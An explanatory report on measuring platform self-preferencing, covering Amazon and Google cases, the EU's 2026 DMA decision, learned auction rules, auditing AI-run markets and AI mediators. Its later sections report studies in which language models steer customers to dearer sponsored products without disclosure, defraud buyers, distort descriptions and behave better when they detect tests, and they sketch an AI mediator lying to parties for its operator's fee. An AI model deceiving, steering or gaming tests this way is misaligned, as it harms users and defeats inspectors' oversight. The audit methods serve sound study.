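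The equal-quality comparison indicates favouritism in both columns. The outcome test indicates it only in the right-hand column, where the shop's charger sells worse than a product in position 2 normally does. In the left-hand column, shoppers like something about the shop's charger that the investigator hasn't recorded, perhaps a sturdier plug or a name they trust.

Randomly swapping the chargers' positions would show whether the present order sells more. Detecting the difference between 7.6 and 6.4 sales takes about 7,700 searches per group, by the formula used for the coin-flip test. A panel of 500 people who each search for a charger once a week would need about seven months to complete the searches for both groups.

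The outcome test can also clear a platform that favours itself. Suppose shoppers are equally likely to buy either charger until the shop puts a "recommended" badge on its own, raising that charger's purchase rate from 8% to 12%. The shop's charger then sells 6 units in position 2, as many as an outside product normally does, but only because of the badge. An experiment should therefore vary badges, pictures and other forms of prominence as well as position.

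The choice of outcome matters too. If the shop measures success by its own profit, its $6 margin makes its charger look like the better result in both columns. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, avoid this by defining bias in terms of what consumers and sellers gain. Write C for consumers' gain, S for sellers' gain and w for the weight given to consumers. A ranking is unbiased if it maximises

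w × C + (1 − w) × S

for some weight w between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose one ranking gives consumers 10 and sellers 4, another gives them 8 and 7, and a third gives them 7 and 6. The first ranking is best if w, the weight on consumers, is above 0.6, and the second is best if w is below 0.6. The third is not best at any weight, because both groups would do better under the second. By this definition, a platform may rank its own products first if that serves consumers and sellers, and it may give either group more weight, but it may not choose a ranking when another would be better for both.

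### What researchers found at Amazon

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to those of outside sellers. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recruited a panel of shoppers who installed a custom browser extension. The extension recorded their searches, where each product appeared and its features.

Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying for sponsored placement. If paying moved a product up ten places, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six. This equal-quality comparison can't rule out that shoppers like Amazon's brands for reasons the study's browser extension didn't record. But browser extensions can also hide or move products on the page, so outsiders could test that explanation without Amazon's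 help.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) reaches a different result. It measures how visible an offer is across the whole platform instead of its position in particular searches. Its two tests on three of Amazon's national sites found almost no evidence of self-preferencing. Among best-selling products on the French site, however, Amazon's own products had a visibility advantage of 4.9%.

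The two measures can disagree about the same products. Suppose 1,000 people search for "phone charger", and 500 of them see the shop's charger in position 2 while 200 see the outside one in position 6. Another 500 people search for "travel charger", where the outside charger is in position 1, which 70% of shoppers look at, and the shop's charger doesn't appear. That adds 350 people who see the outside charger, for a total of 550, compared with 500 for the shop's. The shop's charger leads in the more popular search but is less visible overall. The better measure depends on the complaint. An average over the whole site doesn't help a seller who lost the top place for "phone charger". A regulator who wants to know whether a platform systematically favours itself needs evidence from more than a few searches.

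*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* used anonymous searches, which remove the effect of a shopper's past purchases, so its result doesn't show whether Amazon favours itself in personalised rankings. A browser extension is better suited to studying those. The paper also includes a survey in which consumers overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favoured its own products but were unlikely to buy less from it as a result, so suspicion alone puts little pressure on the platform.

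Reimers and Waldfogel compare two ways of testing for bias, using simulations in which the ranking's true bias is known. They then apply both to data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify. They point out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers the right to access some platform data, would make such tests easy to run.

### Google Shopping, Amazon's Featured Offer and Coupang

Authorities can demand internal records, so they don't have to infer the ranking rule from its results. In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for displaying its own price-comparison service more prominently in search results than competing services, as Mondaq recounts. The Commission found that Google's software could demote rival services in the results, while Google's own service was exempt and appeared in a prominent box. The highest-ranked rival appeared on average only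 on the fourth page.

That evidence largely avoids the problem of unobserved quality, because if Google's service was better, it would also have done well under the rules that applied to everyone else. The Commission used data on traffic and clicks to show how much these positions mattered.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024 (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2024). Under the ruling, whether a dominant company breaks competition law by favouring its own products depends on the circumstances, and the competition authority has to show that the conduct could harm competition.

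Amazon's Featured Offer, formerly called the Buy Box, makes the comparison easier. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon chooses which offer shoppers get when they press the main purchase button. Because the product is identical, the offers can differ only in price, delivery and seller. If Amazon sells headphones for $50 and an equally reliable outside seller offers them for $47 with the same delivery, Amazon would struggle to explain why it featured its own offer. The European Commission suspected that Amazon's selection rules favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services. It closed the case in December 2022 after Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer when it differed enough in price or delivery. The Commission therefore never ruled on whether Amazon had broken the law.

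The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. According to Waldfogel, the agency claimed that Amazon's search results favour the company's own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality". To prove that Amazon knew this, the agency needs internal records as well as search rankings. The court scheduled the trial for February 2027.

A platform can also manipulate the reviews and ratings used to judge quality. In June 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission announced a fine of about 140 billion won against the online shop Coupang, which it accused of pushing its own products up the rankings and having employees write favourable reviews of its own brands. Coupang denied wrongdoing and challenged the order in court. If employees' reviews raise a product's rating from 4.0 to 4.8 stars, an investigator who compares it with outside products rated 4.8 will think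 it deserves its position. Because the equal-quality comparison is unreliable when the platform's ratings are, an investigator should repeat it without them.

### The Commission's 2026 decision on Google Search

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids very large platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to rank their own services more favourably than similar services of others. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had broken this rule, and fined it €460 million. The decision covers Google's services for comparing products, flights, trains and accommodation, as well as its Maps, translation, sports and games services. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, which goes through the full text, counts nine because it lists local places separately from Maps.

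The Commission had to establish three things:

- Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the search results. A hotel unit with a map, filters and live prices qualifies, because people can compare offers there and start a booking. So does a game of solitaire that Google programmed itself.
- Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results. "Similar" means that they do the same tasks, whether or not users would switch between them.
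- Google treats its own service more favourably. This includes how often it appears, how much information and how many pictures it gets, and what users can do with it, as well as its position.

The test is met if Booking.com couldn't get the same display as Google's hotel service however good it was, so the Commission doesn't have to decide which service is better. According to PPC Land, Google's product results had their own tab at the top of the page and detailed previews with prices, ratings and shipping costs, while no individual rival could get an equivalent tab. Buttons in local results led to Google Maps, but rival services had no comparable link to their maps. The Commission also held that Google can't require rivals to become its business partners to get equal prominence, because they would then be supplying Google's service instead of competing with it.

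The Commission didn't have to prove harm either. Google objected that there was no evidence of damage to rivals, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that the rule applies regardless of the effects on competition. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than the competition law used in Google Shopping, but a breach by itself doesn't show that a different page would be better for anyone.

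Google's main defence was that a hotel unit or a table of football scores is simply a modern search result, since the law allows results in any format, including direct answers. It added that a separate service exists only if people use it for a different purpose, which the Commission should prove with evidence about users. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but it judged each unit's purpose by its functions, without asking users. It also gave weight to where the information came from. Google's sports results rely mostly on data licensed from selected suppliers, so in the Commission's view they don't come from a search across all websites.

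In its submission *DMA Public Consultation* (2025), Google's parent company, Alphabet, complained that in such cases a company's lawyers see the Commission's file only in a data room, under restrictive conditions, and the company itself never sees all the evidence. According to the decision, Google's advisers received non-confidential versions of every document used in the preliminary findings.

The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover for 2025, although the law allowed up to 10%. The Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the Act. The breach began in March 2024 and had lasted about 28 months. The order to stop may matter more than the fine, because the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that Google fails to comply.

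### Google's new results page

Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence from its own. On 8 September 2026 it introduced a new results page in Europe. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google changed how comparison services appear and added separate units for suppliers in searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* (Foo) describes one specialised search engine at the top, followed by two more with fewer details, then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google's software still decides the order.

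Google described the change as the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. It said tests with millions of European users had found high dissatisfaction, with people having to retype their searches. It also said earlier changes under the Act had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* (2026) points out that Google hasn't published the data or methods behind these figures. Google also designed the page it was criticising, and it had reason to make compliance look harmful.

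When it announced the fine, the Commission called the changes Google was then testing for free services such as hotels and flights "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing shopping ads and sports results. Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890m Google DMA Fine* reported that Google was considering an appeal. In September, Google confirmed that it was appealing two other orders, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Those orders require Google to open Android to other companies' AI software and to share search data with rival search engines.

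### When favouring your own service helps users

Someone searching for a hotel in Porto may well want to see a map with prices immediately, not a list of websites that each have their own map. A search engine can show that map quickly because it already has the query and the data. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker argues on Google's behalf that the law forces the company to remove features people love, to the benefit of "a small group of self-serving complainants".

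Equal treatment can also hurt the businesses it might seem to protect. A hotel keeps the full price of a booking made on its own website. If a comparison site takes the most prominent place and charges a 15% commission, the hotel keeps €85 of every €100, even though the guest may have been looking for that hotel anyway. The economist Michael Katz doubts that fairness is a reliable guide here. In *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits* (2024), he shows that self-preferencing can strengthen or weaken competition among existing companies and can make it easier or harder for new ones to enter. He concludes that authorities should examine the actual effects in each case.

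Google's post *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* (Bethell, 2024) reports that when Google removed hotel features from its European search results, users were less satisfied and took longer to find hotels, and more of them gave up. Hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic, while traffic to comparison sites stayed roughly the same. If the hotel features had mainly been taking visitors from comparison sites, those sites should have gained when the features were removed. This supports Google's side, although the post gives no sample size or duration, and habits may take longer to change than a test lasts.

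But the test compared Google's hotel features with no hotel features. It can show that people like a map with prices, but not whether Google's own service has to provide it. The page introduced in September gave rivals more prominence but also removed real-time prices, so user complaints could be about either change.

An experiment could separate the two by randomly showing people one of four pages:

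| | With live prices and filters | Without live prices and filters |
|---|---|---|
| **Google's service most prominent** | Page A | Page B |
| **Rival services equally prominent** | Page C | Page D |

The difference between pages A and B shows how much the features help users. Pages A and C have the same features, so the difference between them shows how much users gain from Google's privileged position. If people find a suitable hotel as quickly on page C as on page A and pay no more for it, the features don't justify the privilege. If they take longer on page C because rivals' prices are out of date or their maps load badly, Google's defence is stronger.

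The experiment should record repeated searches, the price of the booking and the hotel's income after commission, as well as clicks. It should run long enough for users to get used to an unfamiliar page. Someone other than Google should choose the groups and check that page C works as well as Google could reasonably make it. Internal documents from before the dispute would also help. If Google's engineers chose the layout because it helped users, we would expect their test reports to include a comparison with a page like C.

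The same questions now arise for AI-written answers. The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to both, and talks continue, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). An answer that recommends two booking sites in a paragraph has no numbered positions, and the next person to ask may get different wording. An investigator would have to ask the same question many times and record how often each service appears, how the answers describe it and whether they link to it. Sales data would matter even more than for a ranked list, because a user who reads only the answer may never see the alternatives.

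## Inspecting an operator whose rules are learned by a model

An investigator who asks an AI service the same question every week for three months may be studying a dozen different models, because the operator keeps retraining and replacing them. Auctions have the same problem when a trained model sets the reserve prices or picks the winners, since engineers may update the model every week. Nobody can read the model's rule, either, the way a bidder can read "the winner pays the second-highest bid".

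### What counts as a deviation when the rule keeps changing

Suppose an advertiser bids $5 against the same rivals two weeks running. It pays $3.00 in the first week and $3.40 in the second, because the operator retrained its reserve-price model over the weekend. Whether the extra 40 cents is a deviation depends on what the operator promised:

- A frozen version. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model and promises to use that model until a certain date. Replacing it early breaks the promise. Proofs that a given model ran can enforce this, but the operator can't improve the model until then.
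- A stated objective. The operator promises to train every version to maximise, say, the websites' revenue. The increase is legitimate if that was the target, and a breach if the engineers also rewarded the model for raising the operator's own fees. Prices alone rarely reveal the difference.
- Stated properties. The operator promises, for example, that a bidder's own past bids never affect its reserve price. The increase is a breach if last week's bids caused it, whichever version was running.

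Stated properties are the most useful to participants because they still apply after the model is retrained, so a bidder can rely on them when deciding how much to bid. The operator should also record which version of the model made each decision, or nobody can check afterwards whether the properties held.

Announced terms can also be so loose that almost nothing breaks them. Google's *Auction model*, a help page for websites that sell advertising space through Google Ad Manager, says that the highest net bid wins, after an adjustment for the chance that the ad fails to appear. A $5 bid with a 50% chance of a billable view therefore beats a $10 bid with a 10% chance. But Google may also run "limited experiments" that modify the auction's mechanics, change the price a website has set, or discount certain buyers' bids. The page doesn't define "limited", so Google could discount a $10 bid by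 30%, let an $8 bid win, and call this an experiment. The firmest remaining promise is that the winner never pays more than its bid, "regardless of any optimizations".

### How a network learns an auction

Operators have a legitimate reason to use learned rules. The economist Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising strategy-proof auction for a single item in 1981, but theorists made little progress with several items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to find good auctions instead. Their network takes every bidder's bid for every item and outputs each bidder's chance of getting each item and the payment. The payment is a fraction of what the bidder said those items were worth, so an honest bidder doesn't expect to lose by taking part.

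Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of bidders' values.
2. For each bidder, search for the false bid that would gain the most.
3. Adjust the network so that revenue rises and these gains shrink.
4. From time to time, increase the penalty on the gains.

The gain from lying is again called regret, but this version is stricter than the one for bidders' own experiments:

regretᵢ = E[max over b of uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)].

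Here uᵢ is bidder i's profit, vᵢ is its true value, and v₋ᵢ is the others' bids. The maximum is inside the average, so the bidder may pick a different lie for each set of rival bids, as if it could see them. An auction with zero regret for every bidder is strategy-proof.

Dütting and colleagues recovered almost all the known optimal auctions for several items this way, with very little regret, and found new auctions for up to five bidders and ten items. They also proved that low regret on the training sample carries over to new bidders, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the new bidders' values come from the same distribution as the training sample, so it doesn't apply if the market changes.

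"Approximately strategy-proof" therefore describes average regret. An average regret of one cent may mean that every bidder can gain a cent by lying, or that one in a hundred can gain a dollar. The measured figure can also be too low, because the search for lies in step 2 can miss the most profitable one.

### Certifying what a bidder could gain by lying

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search with an exact calculation. Its networks use simple units that, for example, either pass on their input or output zero. A solver can then work through the combinations of active and inactive units, discard groups that can't contain the best lie, and prove the most a bidder with given values and rivals could gain by lying.

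In auctions of two items to one or two bidders, with each item worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, the certified gain averaged between 0.004 and 0.019, less than 1% of the most a bidder could earn. In a few cases it was about 0.1, or 5%. The ordinary search found only about 60% to 80% of the true average gain, so an operator that reports a regret of 0.010 from such a search may have a true regret of 0.015.

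Revenue can also reveal that a learned auction isn't strategy-proof. The best strategy-proof auction of two items to one bidder earns 0.55 on average. One of Curry and colleagues' networks earned 0.593, with a certified gain from lying of 0.019, and another earned 0.569, with a gain of 0.004. They could exceed 0.55 only because they weren't fully strategy-proof, and the revenue figures assume that bidders tell the truth anyway. If a supposedly strategy-proof auction earns more than the theoretical maximum, an inspector should look for false bids that benefit the bidder.

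Each certificate covers one combination of values. With two bidders and three items, a certificate took 161 seconds on average, so checking 1,000 random combinations would take about 45 hours. If none showed a gain above 0.1, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations do. Curry and colleagues point to networks for a single item or a single bidder that are strategy-proof by construction, so the inspector would not need to sample combinations for them.

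A certificate doesn't cover lies by the operator, which can still feed an invented bid to a perfectly strategy-proof network.

### A program that learns what one bidder will pay

In this example, an advertiser named Dana values each of thousands of similar ad views at $10 and bids that amount in a second-price auction for each one. Her strongest rival's bid is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $10. A program sets a personal reserve price for her, starting at $4. Every day it tries a reserve 5% higher in a random half of her auctions, and adopts it if she pays more in total in that half than in the other.

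As long as the reserve r is at most $10, Dana wins every auction and pays 5 + r²/20 dollars on average.

| Dana's reserve | Her average payment | Her average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $5.80 | $4.20 |
| $6.00 | $6.80 | $3.20 |
| $8.00 | $8.20 | $1.80 |
| $9.63 | $9.63 | $0.37 |
| Above $10 | $0 | $0 |

Every increase up to $10 raises revenue, so after 18 days the reserve is $9.63. The program rejects the next step, to $10.11, because it would lose all of Dana's business. Nobody asked the program to find out what Dana would pay, but it finds her highest price just by comparing revenue. Unlike the program in the stamp example, it doesn't see the bids before it sets the reserve.

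If Dana works this out, she will do best in the long run by bidding about $5. The reserve then stops just below $5, and she wins half the auctions and keeps about $2.50 per auction on average. Although the operator announced a second-price auction, she pays about what she bids once the reserve has risen, as she would in a first-price auction.

The remedy is to set each bidder's reserve from other people's bids only:

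reserve for i = f(past bids of everyone except i).

Suppose nine similar advertisers bid $3, $4, $5, $6, $6, $7, $8, $9 and $12. If the operator could charge all of them one price, $6 would bring in the most, a total of $36 from the six who would pay it. Dana's reserve is then $6 whether she bid $10 or $7 last week, so she has no reason to bid less than her value. With thousands of advertisers, the operator can split them at random into two groups and use each group's bids to set the other group's reserves.

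This separation can be incomplete. Dana's total spending, budget and share of auctions won all depend on her past bids, so a model that receives any of these still has information about those bids. A category such as "piano shops in Lyon" may contain only Dana, or Dana and a second account she owns. Her bids may also affect her reserve indirectly, through rivals who react to them. To test the separation, an inspector can alter Dana's past bids, retrain the model, and check that her reserve stays the same apart from random variation between training runs.

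The operator gives up some revenue, but personal predictions are risky for it too. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) studies auctions that use a machine-learned prediction of each bidder's value, and that prediction is sometimes completely wrong. When values varied enormously between bidders, one design's revenue fell to about 82% of the optimum, while a more cautious design stayed above roughly 98%.

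### When the platform also does the bidding

Many advertisers now let an ad platform's software bid for them in the platform's own auction. They set the average amount they are willing to pay for each sale their ads produce, and the software is supposed to get as many sales as it can at that average price. But the platform earns more when the advertiser pays more.

In *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) argue that an advertiser who distrusts the operator should still prefer this arrangement to naming a fixed bid. In their model, the operator can change the reserve after seeing what the advertiser submitted. Suppose each sale is worth $10 to the advertiser, and 100 sales are available at minimum prices spread evenly between $0 and $20.

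| Advertiser submits | Operator's reserve | Sales | Average price | Advertiser's profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of $10 | None, as promised | 50 | $5 | $250 | $250 |
| Bid of $10 | Raised to $10 | 50 | $10 | $0 | $500 |
| Bid of $5 | Raised to $5 | 25 | $5 | $125 | $125 |
| Target average of $5 | None, by choice | 50 | $5 | $250 | $250 |

If the bid is fixed, the operator does best by setting the reserve equal to it. If the software instead has a target for its average cost per sale, a higher reserve raises the cost of the cheap sales, and the software must give up expensive ones to stay within the target. A reserve of $3 would cut sales from 50 to 45 and revenue from $250 to $225, so it is in the operator's own interest to keep its promise.

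Both authors work at Google, which sells this kind of bidding. Their result shows only that distrust could explain its popularity, and they mention simpler explanations, such as the effort it saves advertisers. They prove that a distrustful advertiser still prefers the target when there are several bidders, but not that the operator would then leave the reserve unchanged.

The model also assumes that the platform's software bids as promised and counts sales correctly. Suppose 20 of the 50 customers would have bought without seeing an ad. Then the advertiser has paid $250 for 30 extra sales, or $8.33 each, while the platform's report shows the $5 per sale that the advertiser asked for. The advertiser can check this by withholding ads from a random group of people and comparing sales.

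Evidence from real markets is limited. The European Commission found that Google Ads bid mostly on Google's own exchange, so the conflict of interest exists in practice. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) cites a study by Saremi and Subramanian in which automated bidding changed prices and the return on sponsored placement.

An advertiser that runs its own bidding software still depends on the operator for data. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) examines a first-price auction whose operator exaggerates the competing bids it reports to losers. Suppose an ad view is worth $10 and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $10. Software trained on honest reports will learn to bid $5. If the operator invents a second bid from the same range and reports the higher of the two, the software will learn to bid $6.67. The advertiser's average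 profit drops from $2.50 to $2.22, and its average payment rises from $2.50 to $4.44.

### Experiments with language models in the market

Experiments in which a language model runs an auction and can misreport bids are hard to find. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models bid, but ordinary code determines the winner and the payment. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft where models act for customers and businesses, but fixed software again runs the market.

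*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of an operator told to favour the company running it. The researchers had 23 language models recommend flights. They instructed each model to give priority to airlines that paid the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. Each had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

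| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, the models did this to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They rarely lied about facts. But in a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus, which had favoured the sponsor least often of the five, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of cases. So a model can do well on one kind of favouritism and badly on another. Newer models have since replaced all five, so an inspector would have to rerun the test on whichever model the operator uses.

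A perfectly obedient model passes on whatever bias the operator puts into its instructions, so customers have little reason to be reassured even if these models were only following them.

Experiments with models as sellers are more common and show that a model may cheat without any such instruction. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played experts who, like car mechanics, know whether the customer needs a big repair or a small one. The experts tried to defraud customers both when told to pursue their own interest and when given no objective. Telling them to care about fairness or the total benefit almost eliminated the fraud. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, letting customers recognise experts who had cheated them had only small and inconsistent effects.

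In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), simulated sellers run by GPT-4o, an older model, passed off poor goods as good ones when only customer ratings restrained them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that went to the buyer if the claim proved false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) scored newer models on honesty in bargaining, from 0 to 4. Every model tested averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 when it knew something the other side didn't, although the judge was also a language model. In *Toolflation* (2026), competition alone led sellers' agents with neutral instructions to distort their product descriptions.

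An operator that serves AI shoppers may be able to steer sales without lying. In the Microsoft market, models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. If a platform's software learned to deliver its affiliates' offers a second early, those affiliates would win most of the sales. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit such weaknesses without any agreement and without knowing why it works. Customers may not complain, either. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models of different strength traded for employees, and the employees who got worse deals didn't notice.

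### An inspector's checklist

Financial regulators already inspect automated traders. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records. With a language model, however, the order log shows what the software ordered but no longer why. The model's written reasons may be wrong, its stored memory affects later decisions, and its supplier can replace the model underneath. An inspector of an AI-run market should therefore ask for five things:

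1. **Version record.** For every decision, the operator records the fingerprint of the model, its instructions, its settings and its stored memory, and keeps each version in working order. This exposes an unannounced replacement. It can miss a separate program that edits the model's output afterwards, and it doesn't show whether the version was fair.
2. **Training objective.** The inspector needs the exact reward, the training data, and the measure that decided which version went live. If engineers train ten versions to price fairly and release the one that earns the most, they have optimised for revenue after all. The objective can still look harmless when the result is not. Dana's program had the ordinary goal of raising revenue.
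3. **Input log.** The log should contain everything the model received, with times. It shows, for example, whether the winner's bid arrived before the model set the reserve. It can miss stand-ins for forbidden data, such as a profit margin that is higher for the platform's own products. The operator can also leave things out, so the inspector should compare the log with participants' own receipts.
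4. **Replay of past auctions.** The inspector runs the recorded version on the recorded inputs and compares the results. If the operator altered one result in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector then changes one detail at a time, such as the winner's bid or the owner of a product, and checks whether the price or ranking moves when it shouldn't. Replay takes invented bids at face value.
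5. **Tests on planted cases.** The inspector submits pairs of offers that differ only in who owns or sponsors them. This can reveal favouritism even when the model's reasons sound fair. It can miss favouritism that appears only in rare situations or only towards certain customers.

Replay can also mislead an inspector about the effects of a new rule, because it holds everyone's past behaviour fixed. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which AI assistants saved their users $13.70 per day when the sellers' behaviour stayed the same. Once the sellers, also language models, could adapt, the saving fell to $8.70.

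Planted cases have a similar limit, because a model's behavior may depend on which other models it interacts with. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four language models set prices against each other, and the mix of models determined how high prices stayed. Testing each model alone would not have predicted this. Written answers are even harder to check. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still steer the user towards what the platform wants to sell.

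*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. If the operator changes the model weekly, a certificate that takes a month to issue will describe a model no longer in use. The operator should have to run the replay and the planted cases automatically on every new version before release. The inspector should keep some cases secret so that engineers can't train the model to pass them.

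Secrecy doesn't help if the model can tell a test from a real sale. Language models sometimes detect tests and may behave better as a result. Inspectors should therefore build planted cases from real past transactions, hide them in ordinary traffic, as with bidders' tests, and compare the results with those of similar real sales. If the model recommends the house's product in 5% of planted cases but 30% of matching real ones, it has probably detected the planted cases.

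## Testing an AI that mediates a negotiation

An inspector can check an auction by replaying it and comparing the result with the one the rules prescribe, but a negotiation seldom has a prescribed result. A mediator hears from each side in private and recommends an outcome, and two honest mediators may well recommend different ones. To test an AI in this role, the parties need to know what it can do for them and when the operator would gain by misleading them.

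### What a mediator adds to direct talks

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. Both can gain from a trade unless the owner's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

A mediator could ask the owner and the buyer for their values and propose the price halfway between them. But an owner with a value of $0 would earn more on average by lying. If he is honest, he sells for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an average of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he sells only half the time, but for $90, so he averages $45.

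Myerson works out a plan under which lying gains nothing:

- If the values are $0 and $100, the mediator proposes $50.
- If they are $0 and $20, it proposes $20, and if they are $80 and $100, it proposes $80. But in one out of six such cases, chosen at random, it declares that there is no deal.
- If they are $80 and $20, there is no deal.

An owner with a value of $0 now earns $33.33 on average whether he lies or not. The plan loses some good trades, but Myerson shows that no mediation plan can lose fewer.

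The parties have to believe that the mediator will turn down those deals. If it never did, an owner would earn $35 on average by being honest and $40 by lying. A mediator that earns a fee on every deal has no reason to turn any down, and the parties can't tell when it should have. The parties also have to believe that it won't reveal one party's report to the other. An owner who learned that the buyer had reported $100 could claim a value of $80 and earn $66.67 on average instead of $50.

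*Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) uses the term "communication equilibrium" for this kind of arrangement, in which no participant expects to gain by misreporting to the mediator or departing from its recommendations.

A mediator can reach some outcomes that direct talks can't, because it can use a secret without revealing it. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) describes a laboratory game in which two players divide 100 points. If they don't agree, they fight and the total shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equals get 35 each. A strong player who knows that his opponent is weak will refuse an equal split, so a weak player has good reason to hide her weakness. If she admits it to a mediator, the mediator can propose 50 points each without explaining why. The strong player should accept if he thinks there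 is at least a 4 in 7 chance that she is also strong.

In theory, the best mediation plan for this game leads to agreement 87% of the time when half the players are strong. Casella and colleagues had a computer run that plan for 72 people. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they wrote directly to their opponents. But the pairs agreed only 55% of the time with the computer and 57% without it. Some weak players still claimed to be strong, which made an offer of 50 points less convincing, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of such offers. So even a mediator that keeps every promise may achieve little if the parties don't trust each other to be honest with it.

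### Why a biased mediator can be easier to believe

Mediators often tell one side how far the other will go. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator with no stake in the dispute may be less believable on this point than a biased one. Suppose a mediator tells you that your opponent will fight unless you ask for less. If it only wants to prevent a fight, it would say this whether or not it was true, so you learn nothing. If it partly shares your interests, it would encourage you to ask for more whenever your opponent was likely to give in, so you can believe it when it advises restraint. The bias must be moderate, because a fanatical ally would urge you to demand more than you would if you knew what it knew.

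An earlier draft, Kydd (2002), illustrates this with two wars. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, had his envoy warn Argentina's ruler that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the ruler didn't believe it. In 1999 an envoy from Russia, which was known to side with Yugoslavia's government, persuaded President Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. The comparison is suggestive at best, because NATO had already been bombing Yugoslavia for weeks.

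Although bias can help a mediator with some tasks, a mediator that leans to one side is ineffective when the two sides need to learn to trust each other, according to Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* Wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can offset a limited amount of bias. An AI service that mediates thousands of disputes has such a reputation, but it risks losing it only if someone can catch it lying.

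### A price of $75 instead of $60

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used camera and a buyer would pay up to $80. An AI mediator promises to collect both limits in confidence and propose the midpoint if they overlap. Both parties tell it the truth, so the price should be $60. But the seller has agreed to pay the mediator's operator 10% of whatever he gets above his limit. The mediator tells the buyer that the seller will not go below $70, and proposes $75.

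Neither side sees anything wrong. The buyer sees that $75 is halfway between $70 and his own limit of $80. The seller sees that it is halfway between $40 and $110, and the buyer might have been willing to pay $110. This is a safe deviation because everything each side sees could have happened under the announced rules. It raises the operator's fee from $2 to $3.50 and cuts the buyer's gain from $20 to $5. As with reserve prices, software trained to maximise fees could learn to do this without being told to lie.

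Suppose the operator instead earns $5 for every settlement, whatever the price. The lie about $70 no longer earns anything, and it might make the buyer walk away. But the operator now profits when the mediator produces deals that shouldn't happen. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $50, an honest mediator would say that no deal is possible. The operator earns its $5 if the mediator falsely tells the seller that such cameras now sell for $45 and he lowers his limit to $46.

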